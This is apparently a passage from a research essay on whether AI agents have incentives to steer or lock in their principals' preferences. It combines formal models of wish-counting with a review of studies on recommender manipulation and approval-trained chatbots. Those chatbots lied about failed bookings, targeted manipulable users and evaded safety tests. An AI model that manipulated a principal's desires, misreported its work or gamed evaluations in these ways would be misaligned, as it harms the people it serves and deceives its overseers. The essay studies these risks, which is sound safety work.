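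Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across whole populations. Each simulated person has an assistant that learns the person's values gradually, at a rate λ, and pulls the person back towards what it has learned with strength α. The person also adapts to changing social conditions at a rate *w*. If those conditions change steadily, a single person ends up behind them by

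(α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

steps. With the paper's default values of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for *w*, the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps.

In simulations, Tomašev and colleagues also found that people recovered more slowly from a sudden social change when the pull was stronger. After one extreme change, people with a strong pull remained poorly adapted but kept using their assistants, which still seemed to understand them. This counts as harmful in the model because the researchers assume that people do better when their values fit current conditions. Someone who thought those conditions were unjust might prefer slow adaptation.

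The pull that holds people back is written into the model's equations, not chosen by the assistants. The model shows that lock-in can happen without an agent having any reason to cause it, but not that a goal-directed agent would have such a reason. Faster learning reduces the lag. An assistant with λ set to zero would never update its picture of the person, much like an agent with an initial-preference goal. The person would then fall further behind for as long as conditions kept changing.

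## Whether granting present wishes favours fewer future ones

An agent's goal must specify how to count preferences, as well as whose preferences to serve and from what time. Over fifteen years the landowner will want many things besides a wood, such as a mended path, a bench by the stream and owls. An agent that tries to grant her wishes will succeed with some and fail with others. If its goal covers her later wishes as well as her present ones, how it scores those successes and failures determines whether the agent does better with a principal who wants a lot or a little.

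### Three ways of counting

In a hypothetical example, the agent can follow one of three policies. It can leave the landowner free, so that she forms ten later wishes and it grants 80% of them. It can restrict her to two wishes and grant both. Or it can encourage wishes that are easy to grant, so that she forms thirty and it grants 95% of them.

| Policy | Later wishes | Granted | Ungranted | Share granted |
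|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave her free** | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Restrict her** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Encourage easy wishes** | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 |

An agent scored on the number of wishes it grants would interfere with its principal's wishes by encouraging easy ones. An agent scored on the share it grants would restrict her wishes, and so would one that tries to minimise ungranted wishes.

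The first way of counting favours more wishes. The other two favour fewer, but only because having few wishes is the surest way to avoid failures. The second and third agents would still prefer her to have thirty easy wishes rather than ten ordinary ones.

That preference assumes that the easy wishes replace her ordinary ones. If she kept her original ten and the agent added twenty that it was certain to grant, it would grant 28 out of 30. The share granted would rise from 80% to about 93%, but two wishes would still be ungranted. Adding easy wishes therefore improves the score of an agent judged on the share of wishes it grants, but not of one judged on the number it fails to grant.

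A goal can also combine the first two counts by adding 1 for each granted wish and subtracting *w* for each ungranted one. Leaving her free then scores 8 − 2*w*, restricting her scores 2, and encouraging easy wishes scores 28.5 − 1.5*w*. Restricting her scores higher than leaving her free when *w* is above 3, but higher than encouraging easy wishes only when *w* is above about 17.7.

Philosophers use similar counts to measure a person's well-being. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) gives formulas for four of them, in which each desire has a strength *D* and a degree of satisfaction *S* between 0 and 1. A designer could use any of the four as an agent's goal. The last column below shows when such an agent would welcome one more wish, if it grants each wish either fully or not at all and the new wish doesn't affect the others.

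| What counts | Name of the theory | Formula | Chance of granting a new wish that makes it welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Granted wishes** | Totalism | Σ *D* × *S* | Above 0 |
| **Granted minus ungranted** | Differentialism | Σ *D* × (2*S* − 1) | Above 1/2 |
| **Share granted** | Proportionalism | Σ *D* × *S* / Σ *D* | Above the share granted so far |
| **Ungranted wishes** | Antifrustrationism | −Σ *D* × (1 − *S*) | None, though a wish it is certain to grant does no harm |

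If an agent is scored on the share of its principal's wishes that it grants, and it already grants 95% of them, a new wish that it had a 90% chance of granting would lower its expected score. It would therefore prefer that she not form that wish. As the share it grants rises, more of her possible new wishes would lower its score, so it favours fewer of them.

Because the formulas include the strength of each wish, the agent could also raise its score without changing which wishes she has. It could make her want the bench more once it is there, if it counts granted wishes, or care less about the owls that never came, if it counts ungranted ones.

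A limited budget makes even the first agent more selective. If the budget covers only eight wishes, an eleventh is useful only if it would use less of the budget than one of those eight. The agent then has a reason to encourage wishes that use little of the budget and discourage those that use a lot, much like the steering agent that persuaded its principal to want a smaller wood.

### Whether a granted wish is better than no wish

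Suppose the agent paints the landowner's gate green and then persuades her to want a green gate. She now has one more granted wish, but this seems to have done her no good, since she was content with the gate before.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998) used the name *antifrustrationism* for the view that, in his words, "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." The Center on Long-Term Risk's research page *Antifrustrationism* summarises this as the view that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than if the preference had never existed.

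Similarly, it is bad to break a promise, but people don't make extra promises just to have kept more of them. The philosopher Peter Singer once suggested treating preferences like entries in a ledger. As Hemmerich explains, creating an unsatisfied preference adds a debit, and satisfying it only cancels that debit.

The main objection to antifrustrationism is that it makes removing a wish as good as granting it. Hemmerich imagines a prisoner, Beth, who badly wants to be free. She could escape through a secret tunnel, which would probably succeed, or take a pill that is certain to remove her wish for freedom. Her other wishes would be satisfied about equally well either way. If the tunnel has a 95% chance of success and her wish has a strength of 10, the tunnel carries an expected loss of 0.5 and the pill carries none. Under antifrustrationism, Beth should therefore take the pill, which Hemmerich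 finds absurd.

Hemmerich adds that none of the other three theories recommends the pill. This is true of totalism, under which removing the wish gains nothing, and of differentialism, under which removing it gains 10 and granting it gains 20. But proportionalism sometimes does recommend the pill. Suppose Beth's wish for freedom is as strong as all her other wishes combined, and the others are 98% satisfied. The pill would leave her at 98% satisfaction, while the tunnel would leave her at an expected 96.5%. Proportionalism recommends the pill whenever the percentage satisfaction of her other wishes is higher than her percentage chance of escape.

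Antifrustrationism also seems to imply that a life with many satisfied desires and one weak unsatisfied desire isn't worth living, because satisfied desires can't make up for the unsatisfied one. Fehige accepts this conclusion. Singer proposed avoiding it by allowing each life some frustration before its score falls below zero, but conceded that the allowance seems arbitrary. It also wouldn't affect an agent's choices, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change which is highest.

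These are objections to antifrustrationism as an account of what is good for people. They give designers a reason not to build an agent with this goal, but they don't show that such an agent would behave differently. A designer could also build an agent with nearly the same goal without having heard of Fehige. For example, an agent scored on how few of its principal's requests remain open at the end of each month gains as much from a request she withdraws as from one it fulfils.

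If the principal has no wishes, the share of her wishes that are granted is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent scored on this share would therefore aim for her to have at least one wish, preferably one it could always grant. Hemmerich describes a depressed woman, Anna, who has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, and proportionalism gives her a perfect score while she lies there.

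### Wishes that are already true

Totalism and differentialism give Anna a low score because she has so few satisfied desires. But they have the opposite problem, because new satisfied desires are too easy to produce. Hemmerich calls a desire *trivially satisfied* if it is already satisfied when a person forms it. In one example, Gertrude turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70, then another to live past 65, then 60, and so on. Both views count each new desire as an improvement in her life, although nothing else about it has changed.

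An agent scored on granted wishes could use this loophole by encouraging the landowner to want things she already has, such as a house with a roof, instead of repairing the path. A person may be able to form only a limited number of such wishes, but Hemmerich argues that they are psychologically realistic. As a pupil, Hemmerich wanted Euler's identity, a famous equation, to be true because it was beautiful, and still wanted this after learning that it had been true all along.

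A designer might try to exclude wishes that were already true when the principal formed them. The agent could avoid this by encouraging a wish slightly earlier. Hemmerich describes Dorothy, who forms a strong desire to live past 50. If she forms it a second before her fiftieth birthday, it counts, but if she forms it on the birthday, it is excluded. Excluding every wish that is almost certain to come true would be worse, because a reliable agent makes many wishes almost certain to come true. If the agent always brings the principal a newspaper, her wish for one tomorrow would no longer count.

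Aversions create another loophole. Under the simplest version of differentialism, a person becomes better off by forming a strong aversion to something that never happens, such as eating a blue apple. The agent could therefore improve its score by teaching the landowner to dread meteorites. Hemmerich suggests that differentialists could close this loophole by giving no credit for aversions to things that never happen.

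All four ways of counting leave the AI a reason to steer the landowner's desires. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) discusses the objection that theories based on satisfied desires treat satisfying a desire as no better than replacing it with an equally strong one that is already satisfied. If the landowner stops wanting owls and comes to want the blackbirds she already has just as much, every formula in the table gives her the same score as if the owls had come.

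The agent must also find out whether it has granted a wish. If it relies on what its principal tells it, it can gain by making her believe the wish has been granted. The approval-seeking genie gains this way in *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), a model in which villagers adopt one of two genies.

### Wishes that breed wishes

So far, the number of later wishes has depended only on the agent's policy. But granting a wish can lead to new ones. Once the landowner has a path through the wood, she may want a bench beside it, and once she has the bench, a view. Hemmerich notes that this often happens in real life.

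Suppose each granted wish leads on average to *m* new ones, and that the agent grants every wish. One wish leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first wish, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*).

The total is 2 if *m* is 0.5 and 10 if *m* is 0.9. Small changes matter more as *m* approaches 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, although a project with an end date will have a finite number of wishes. With *m* at 0.9 and fifteen rounds of wishes, the expected total is about 7.9.

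Satiation is a reason to expect a low *m*. Someone who wanted supper and has eaten it doesn't want another straight away. A landowner whose fence has stopped the deer may not think about fences again for years. Many practical wishes are about removing a nuisance, and they end once it is gone.

Rising wants are a reason to expect a high *m*. A landowner who gets ten acres of oak may start to think forty are possible. New possessions also need looking after, so a pond leads to a wish for someone to clear the weeds. If the agent is competent, she may also begin to ask for things she would never have bothered to do herself. An agent that grants wishes quickly and without complaint might therefore raise *m* without trying to.

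Whether the agent wants a high or low *m* depends again on how it counts. Let *g* be the chance that it grants any given wish, and suppose that ungranted wishes don't lead to new ones. The expected number of wishes is then 1 / (1 − *gm*), provided *gm* is below 1, and a fraction 1 − *g* of them remain ungranted. With *g* at 0.95, the results are as follows:

| New wishes per granted wish | Expected total | Granted | Ungranted |
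|---|---|---|---|
| ***m* = 0.5** | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| ***m* = 0.9** | 6.9 | 6.6 | 0.34 |

An agent scored on the number of wishes it grants would do better with the second landowner, and might suggest the bench once it had finished the path. An agent that minimises ungranted wishes would prefer the first landowner. Across many such chains of wishes, the agent grants 95% of them in both cases, so an agent scored on the share granted has no reason to prefer either landowner. It would have a reason to keep *m* low if later wishes were harder to grant than earlier ones, as red squirrels are harder to provide than oaks.

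An agent that minimises ungranted wishes might seem to have a reason to refuse a wish it could easily grant, because granting it would lead to others that it might fail to grant. If it refuses, it has one ungranted wish. If it grants the wish, the expected number of later failures is

*m* × (1 − *g*) / (1 − *gm*).

The number of failures from granting the wish is less than 1 whenever *m* is less than 1, whatever the agent's failure rate. For example, it is about 0.64 when *m* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.8. If *m* rises to 1.1, it is about 1.8, so the agent does better to end the chain by refusing the first request.

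So when *m* is below 1, even this agent will grant the wishes its principal already has, but it has a reason to stop those wishes from leading to more. It might build the path without mentioning how well a bench would look beside it, or find ways to make her feel that the path was enough. When *m* is above 1, the agent has less reason to refuse a wish if refusing also leads to new ones, since a landowner who can't have a bridge may ask for a ferry.

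### Agents with randomly chosen desires

Each of these predictions requires knowing how the agent's goal counts wishes. Gallow asks what one can predict about a perfectly rational agent, Sia, without knowing anything about her desires. Sia gives every possible world a score for how well it satisfies her desires, and Gallow treats these scores as random. No world has a higher expected score than another, the scores are spread symmetrically around the average, and learning one world's score doesn't help predict any other's.

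Under these assumptions, given any two one-off options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, some options can be more likely than others to be her favourite. Gallow finds three biases of this kind.

Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option's expected score is an average of several scores, so it tends to fall near the middle. A guaranteed outcome's score is more likely to be very high or very low, and Sia picks the option with the highest expected score. Gallow's proof assumes that scores are normally distributed, but a simpler example illustrates the effect. Suppose Sia can choose one of two guaranteed outcomes or one of two lotteries, each giving an even chance of two further outcomes. If all six outcomes have independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that her best option is a guaranteed outcome is 71/120,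 or about 59%. With only one guaranteed outcome and one lottery, it is exactly 50%.

The bias is modest and doesn't rule out any option. Gallow proves that if Sia has *n* options, and no outcome can result from more than one of them, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. With four options, that minimum is 12.5%. In the illustration, each lottery has about a 20% chance of being chosen.

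Sia is also biased towards preserving her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first. She gets whichever prize she now likes better if she keeps them, and the first prize plus whatever comes with having new desires if she changes them. If the values she now places on these three outcomes are random and have the same distribution, the best one is available by keeping her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects the same bias in many decisions, but hasn't shown that it holds for most decisions an agent would face.

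The third bias is towards keeping more choices. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and must either take it, ending the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and their scores have the same distribution, the first is her favourite one time in five, so she usually waits. This bias can also favour dangerous options. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives, she gets the same choice again. With random desires, she is biased towards playing because it can lead to more choices.

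Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own mind. A bias towards an action also doesn't make that action likely. Gallow compares it to people's bias towards round numbers. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

Readers of a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* questioned whether the model could support such conclusions. One objected that similar worlds would probably have similar scores. A goal that gives a high score to forty acres of oak will probably give a high score to thirty-nine, so one score is evidence about the other. Another objected to comparing whole plans, since any two might be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all the best plans begin by acquiring better technology. Gallow accepted that more plans begin this way, which makes Sia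 more likely to choose one, but replied that these plans also leave more to chance, which makes her less likely to. Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger.

### Whether an undecided principal is a source of chance or of options

These two biases have opposite effects when the agent's principal may change her mind. An agent with random desires has some tendency to settle the landowner's future preferences early if they are a source of chance, and to leave them open if they are a source of options. This extends Gallow's paper, which is about an agent's own desires and doesn't consider a principal whose preferences the agent might restrict.

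The difference depends on who makes the later choice. Suppose the landowner hasn't decided between woodland and pasture. If she will decide next year and the agent can't influence her, her decision is a matter of chance from the agent's point of view. If the agent will be able to influence her next year, it will have a choice to make later because she hasn't decided now.

The chances below use the same independent, uniform scores as before. A wood that the agent makes her want today counts as a different outcome from one she comes to want next year.

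| What happens if the agent waits | What it could make her want today | Chance that it waits |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses, with even odds** | Woodland | 50% |
| **She chooses, with even odds** | Woodland or pasture | 29% |
| **She chooses, and the agent then picks one of two ways to carry out her choice** | Woodland, with only one way to carry it out | 67% |
| **The agent chooses for her** | Woodland | 67% |

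In the first row, the agent has only two options, so it shows no bias. In the second, it has two ways to settle her mind and one way to leave it open, so even without any bias it would wait only a third of the time. The bias against chance lowers this from 33% to 29%, so most of the fall between the rows comes from the number of ways the agent can interfere.

The third row is the most encouraging for the landowner, because her decision gives the agent new choices about how to act, and this outweighs the uncertainty about what she will decide. Gallow made a similar point when a reader suggested that eliminating other agents would leave less to chance. Other agents tend to create more decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Eliminating them might also leave much to chance, because the outcome would depend on how they responded. Trying to control the landowner could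 leave much to chance too, since she might react unpredictably if she noticed.

The fourth row has the same figure as the third but is much worse for her, because the agent leaves her undecided only so that it can decide for her later. She may spend a year reading about hay meadows and visiting other people's woods without interference, but then the agent will make her want whichever it prefers. An agent's tendency to keep its own options open therefore protects a principal's freedom only if she is the one who will choose among those options.

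We can infer little from these figures about an agent whose goal is to grant her wishes, because its scores wouldn't be independent. If it cares only that she has what she wants, it scores a wood she wants the same as a pasture she wants. It then has no favourite outcome to secure with its influence, and neither of Gallow's biases applies as simply as it does in the table.

Her indecision can still be expensive for such an agent. If it must order saplings in June and she won't decide until November, it has to prepare for both possibilities or risk preparing for the wrong one. Getting her to decide in May would save money whichever she chose, so the agent could have a reason to do it even if it didn't care whether she ended up with trees or grass.

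## What trained AI systems have been seen to do

An agent has a reason to hurry the landowner if it would save money by her deciding before the end of May. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to test whether trained AI systems act on reasons like this, but more recently they have also studied real people who talk to chatbots.

Suppose the landowner's agent sends her a cheerful report every month, and in the sixth year she still wants a wood. This would be good evidence of lock-in if she would have lost interest without the reports, her interest helps the agent finish the wood, and the agent would have written differently if her interest had not affected its goal. Without that last condition, the agent may just write cheerfully to everybody.

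Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make this last test precise. They imagine training the same system again in a world where its actions have no effect on what people later want. If the two versions would ever act differently in the same situation, the original is exploiting its influence. Unlike the formal definition of an influence incentive, this test excludes side effects, but it doesn't show that the influence is bad. A recommender that rations chess videos so that viewers don't tire of them would also count as exploiting its influence, even though most of its viewers would be glad it did this.

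Studies of real users must also separate changes of belief from changes of preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, add a third possibility, that an AI assistant may lead someone to act against her values without changing her values or beliefs, for example by drafting a public comment that she submits although it doesn't express her view.

### Simulated audiences

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system meant to maximize only its immediate score may still give up some of that score to change its users in ways that raise later scores, depending on how developers train it. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point on the next step. The researchers had set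 the program to ignore the next step, so it should always have defected, and with a simple training method it nearly always did.

They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had recently cooperated was collecting the extra point when the copies were compared, so selection favoured it. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although no copy had planned ahead. Something similar could happen if a company kept whichever recommender had the best figures each month.

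Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated news site. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the site put first, and they came back more or less often depending on how much they liked it. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and one type of reader typically came to dominate the audience. Population-based training changed readers more than the ordinary method only when the recommender predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level it changed them less, so a test on weak systems could have missed the effect.

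The simulation made the readers' interests drift whichever method the researchers used, so the evidence is the difference between the two methods, which had the same measure of success. The news site could also improve its accuracy by losing the readers it couldn't predict. The landowner's agent can't do this because it has only one principal, so it has to either serve her or change her.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles, choosing each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side, an effect that some studies have found on social media. The recommender learned by trial and error to maximize clicks over the whole sequence.

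With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists, and it mostly showed them the centrist articles they already liked.

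The centrists make this the most informative of the early simulations, because the same recommender showed a long run of unpopular articles only where this would change the user and earn more clicks later. The gain was small, though. A "crude" rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever had done best, collected a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the recommender kept learning to polarise people when a harmless policy would have done about as well. The small gain also suggests that a modest penalty for influencing users could have led the recommender to learn a harmless policy instead.

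Russell co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which describes a third simulation. Its simulated users behave a little like Elster's fox. At each step, their preferences move towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy, so the recommender can change what they want by changing what they expect to see. Users with particular preferences choose less randomly, so the recommender gets more reward from serving them.

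The researchers compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one that planned for the long run. They also trained a long-run recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the average total engagement for each recommender, measured first by users' preferences at the time and then by these other two sets of preferences.

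| Preferences used for scoring | Next choice only | Long-run planner | Planner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Those users had at the time** | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| **Initial preferences** | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| **Those formed under random recommendations** | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run planner got the most engagement, but what it gave users would have had almost no value to their earlier selves. This is the pattern Russell warned of. The recommender that looked only at the next choice pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly, so some of the movement did not require planning. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this. The result therefore confirms that ordinary training can find such a strategy where one exists, but it is little evidence of how often one exists.

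### A chatbot trained on approval

Recommenders can influence people only through what they show them, but chatbots can also argue. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, to earn users' approval. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used 28 kinds of conversation with about 128,000 different openings.

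Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political opinions. This was mostly flattery. The users who talked about drugs already wanted them, and each of those conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot won approval by endorsing an existing wish. It had more influence on users who were undecided, for example about whether to try smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and then rated it more highly. The researchers call this part of the set-up unrealistic.

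The booking conversations come closest to steering. Users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned other replies. It often lied that the booking had gone through, and sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the latter case, the chatbot couldn't complete the task, so it encouraged the user to change their mind, which is the opposite of lock-in.

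In another version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other users properly. This is strong evidence that approval was driving the behaviour, because the same chatbot didn't manipulate users who wouldn't reward it. The chatbot didn't need to be told that the 2% were gullible, because other differences between the two groups also let it pick them out.

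The safeguards did less than the researchers expected:

- **Adding safety examples to the training** made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- **Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data** often helped. But in the booking conversations, it put a stop to the lies and left the chatbot talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.
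- **Standard tests for flattery and toxic language** often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot scored no worse than it had before the training.

The researchers also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning would be a poor safeguard for the landowner, whether or not it reflects what actually produces a reply. An agent might write, with apparent concern, that she will be happier if she sticks with the trees.

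All the users in these experiments were language models, so nobody's preferences changed. The chatbot also had little chance to plan, since its conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, the harm didn't increase much, which they attributed to unstable training. The results are good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation aimed at particular people, but they don't show whether a system would try to change someone's preferences over months.

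### Records of real use

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for long-term effects among real users. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant in a whole population and stays dominant. They suspect a feedback loop in which a language model learns opinions from people and repeats them, and people take this as independent support for what they already thought. These people grow more confident, and the next version of the model learns from them again.

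In their mathematical version, everyone is trying to estimate some quantity, and the group settles on a wrong answer when

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1,

where *n* is the number of users, *a* is the weight the model gives to each user's opinion and *b* is the weight each user gives to the model's. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. The researchers also had 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consult a central one about four controversial topics. On every topic, their opinions bunched together near one extreme.

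The real data came from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, and covered 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, variety also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as would be expected from the feedback loop.

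Other things may have changed on those dates too. To rule out a change in who was using the site, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users. All six measures of variety fell after a switch, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. The data also record what people wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed and weaker evidence of what they wanted. Even if the loop is real, the model needn't have a goal that the loop serves.

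Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already suspected. Severe risks to people's value judgments and to their actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations.

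Signs that the harm had actually happened were less common. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. The researchers found no conversation in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgments, the category closest to a change of preference.

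This is less reassuring than it sounds. The method relies on users saying something revealing in the same conversation, and as Russell points out about social media, people whose views have changed don't usually resent it. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen a preference shift slowly over many weeks.

Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions. Training might therefore encourage them, as it did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model of the kind that developers use to score an assistant's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each and checked which ones the model scored highest. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common harmful ones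 were, so on this evidence the scoring neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

### Experiments with people

Experiments can show more clearly that a conversation caused a change. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked to an AI assistant about a conflict. A flattering assistant raised their ratings of how right they were by about 1.06 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51. It also raised their likelihood of using the assistant again by 0.51.

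People's view that they were right is a belief, and their willingness to make up is closer to a preference. But they may have been less willing to make up simply because they thought they had less to apologise for. Flattery resembles lock-in in that it makes people less likely to reconsider, but if the landowner announced that she was sick of trees, a flattering agent would probably tell her that it was a good decision.

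Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a changed preference in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Those who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. The final analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. In another study, conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

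Some of this may be learning rather than a change in preferences. A person who expected a clumsy reply and got a kind one now knows more about AI, but may still want what she always wanted, someone who listens. The researchers had told the AI to be supportive and hadn't given it the goal of winning people over. Still, an agent that did want to control its principal's doubts would benefit from becoming the one she confides in, and these results suggest that ordinary kindness would help it do that.

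In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot the aim of changing people's minds. Fifty-three participants rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about those below 5. The table shows the average ratings given by the participants who returned two weeks later.

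| The chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stricter judgment (26 people)** | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **More lenient judgment (47 people)** | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly moved. Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the persuasion. However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could explain the change. The researchers report further checks that rule this out, but a larger study that also pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

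Chatbots may shift people's values without aiming to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults read people's dilemmas, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Some first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed reply that the same models had helped to write. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. Both groups had read advice from an AI, so the difference came from the conversation itself.

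These experiments are relevant to one premise of the lock-in argument, that an agent could influence its principal with little effort. A few minutes of conversation can be enough to change what people say they value or prefer, at least on some subjects. It might not be enough to keep the landowner committed to forty acres of trees, since she has fifteen years of experience with the work and the bills to weigh against anything the agent tells her.

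### An experiment still to be done

The simulations have systems with a motive but no real people, and the studies of real people mostly have no motive to examine.

| Study | Who changed | Did the change serve the system's goal? | Comparison in which it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Simulated readers | Yes | Only a different training method |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated users | Yes, slightly | Centrists |
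| Carroll and colleagues | Simulated users | Yes | A recommender that ignored later choices |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Yes | Users who didn't reward manipulation |
| Qiu and colleagues | Real users, in what they wrote about | Not tested | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Real users, in beliefs and actions | Unclear | None |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Volunteers | Not tested | None |
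| Shi and colleagues | Volunteers | Not tested | None |
| Teng and colleagues | Volunteers | Yes, because researchers set the goal | A neutral chatbot |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Volunteers | Not tested | None |

No experiment found so far directly tests whether an agent discourages its user from changing their mind about a task. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an imagined case in which a user asks an assistant for help with a report, then begins to doubt that it needs finishing. The assistant apologises for being pushy but keeps finding new ways to recommend the report. It also warns that the user could lose their job without it, which might be true.

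In a direct test, researchers could give an agent a project lasting several sessions and a client who starts to have doubts halfway through. They would train some copies of the agent to finish the project and others to do whatever the client wants by the end. Every client would have the same doubts, and every agent would have the same piece of bad news, such as a survey of deer damage. The researchers would record how often each agent passed the news on. Afterwards, someone else would ask the clients in private what they wanted, since they might have answered the agent out of politeness.

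The direction of the client's doubts should vary as well, because the theories make different predictions about it. Suppose the project is a forty-acre wood:

| What drives the agent | Client begins to want twenty acres | Client begins to want a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock-in** | Argues for the original forty | Objects only if the forty are at risk |
| **Steering** | Encourages her | Discourages her |
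| **Flattery** | Agrees | Agrees |
| **No stake in her wishes** | Advises her as an outsider would | Advises her as an outsider would |

An agent that argued for the original forty acres might still be giving honest advice, or repeating a habit from its training. To find out, researchers could train other agents to finish the project with clients who never changed their minds, whatever the agent said, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires. If those agents were just as reluctant to mention the deer, something other than the effect on the client would be causing their silence.

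Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If one group of agents passed on the bad news 60% of the time and another 50%, researchers would need roughly 390 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulated clients would make that many conversations easy to run, but would show only how the agents behave. To learn whether people's wishes change, researchers would need volunteers and a project in which a persuasive agent could do little harm, such as planning a flower bed.

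## Designing goals that give no reason to influence the principal

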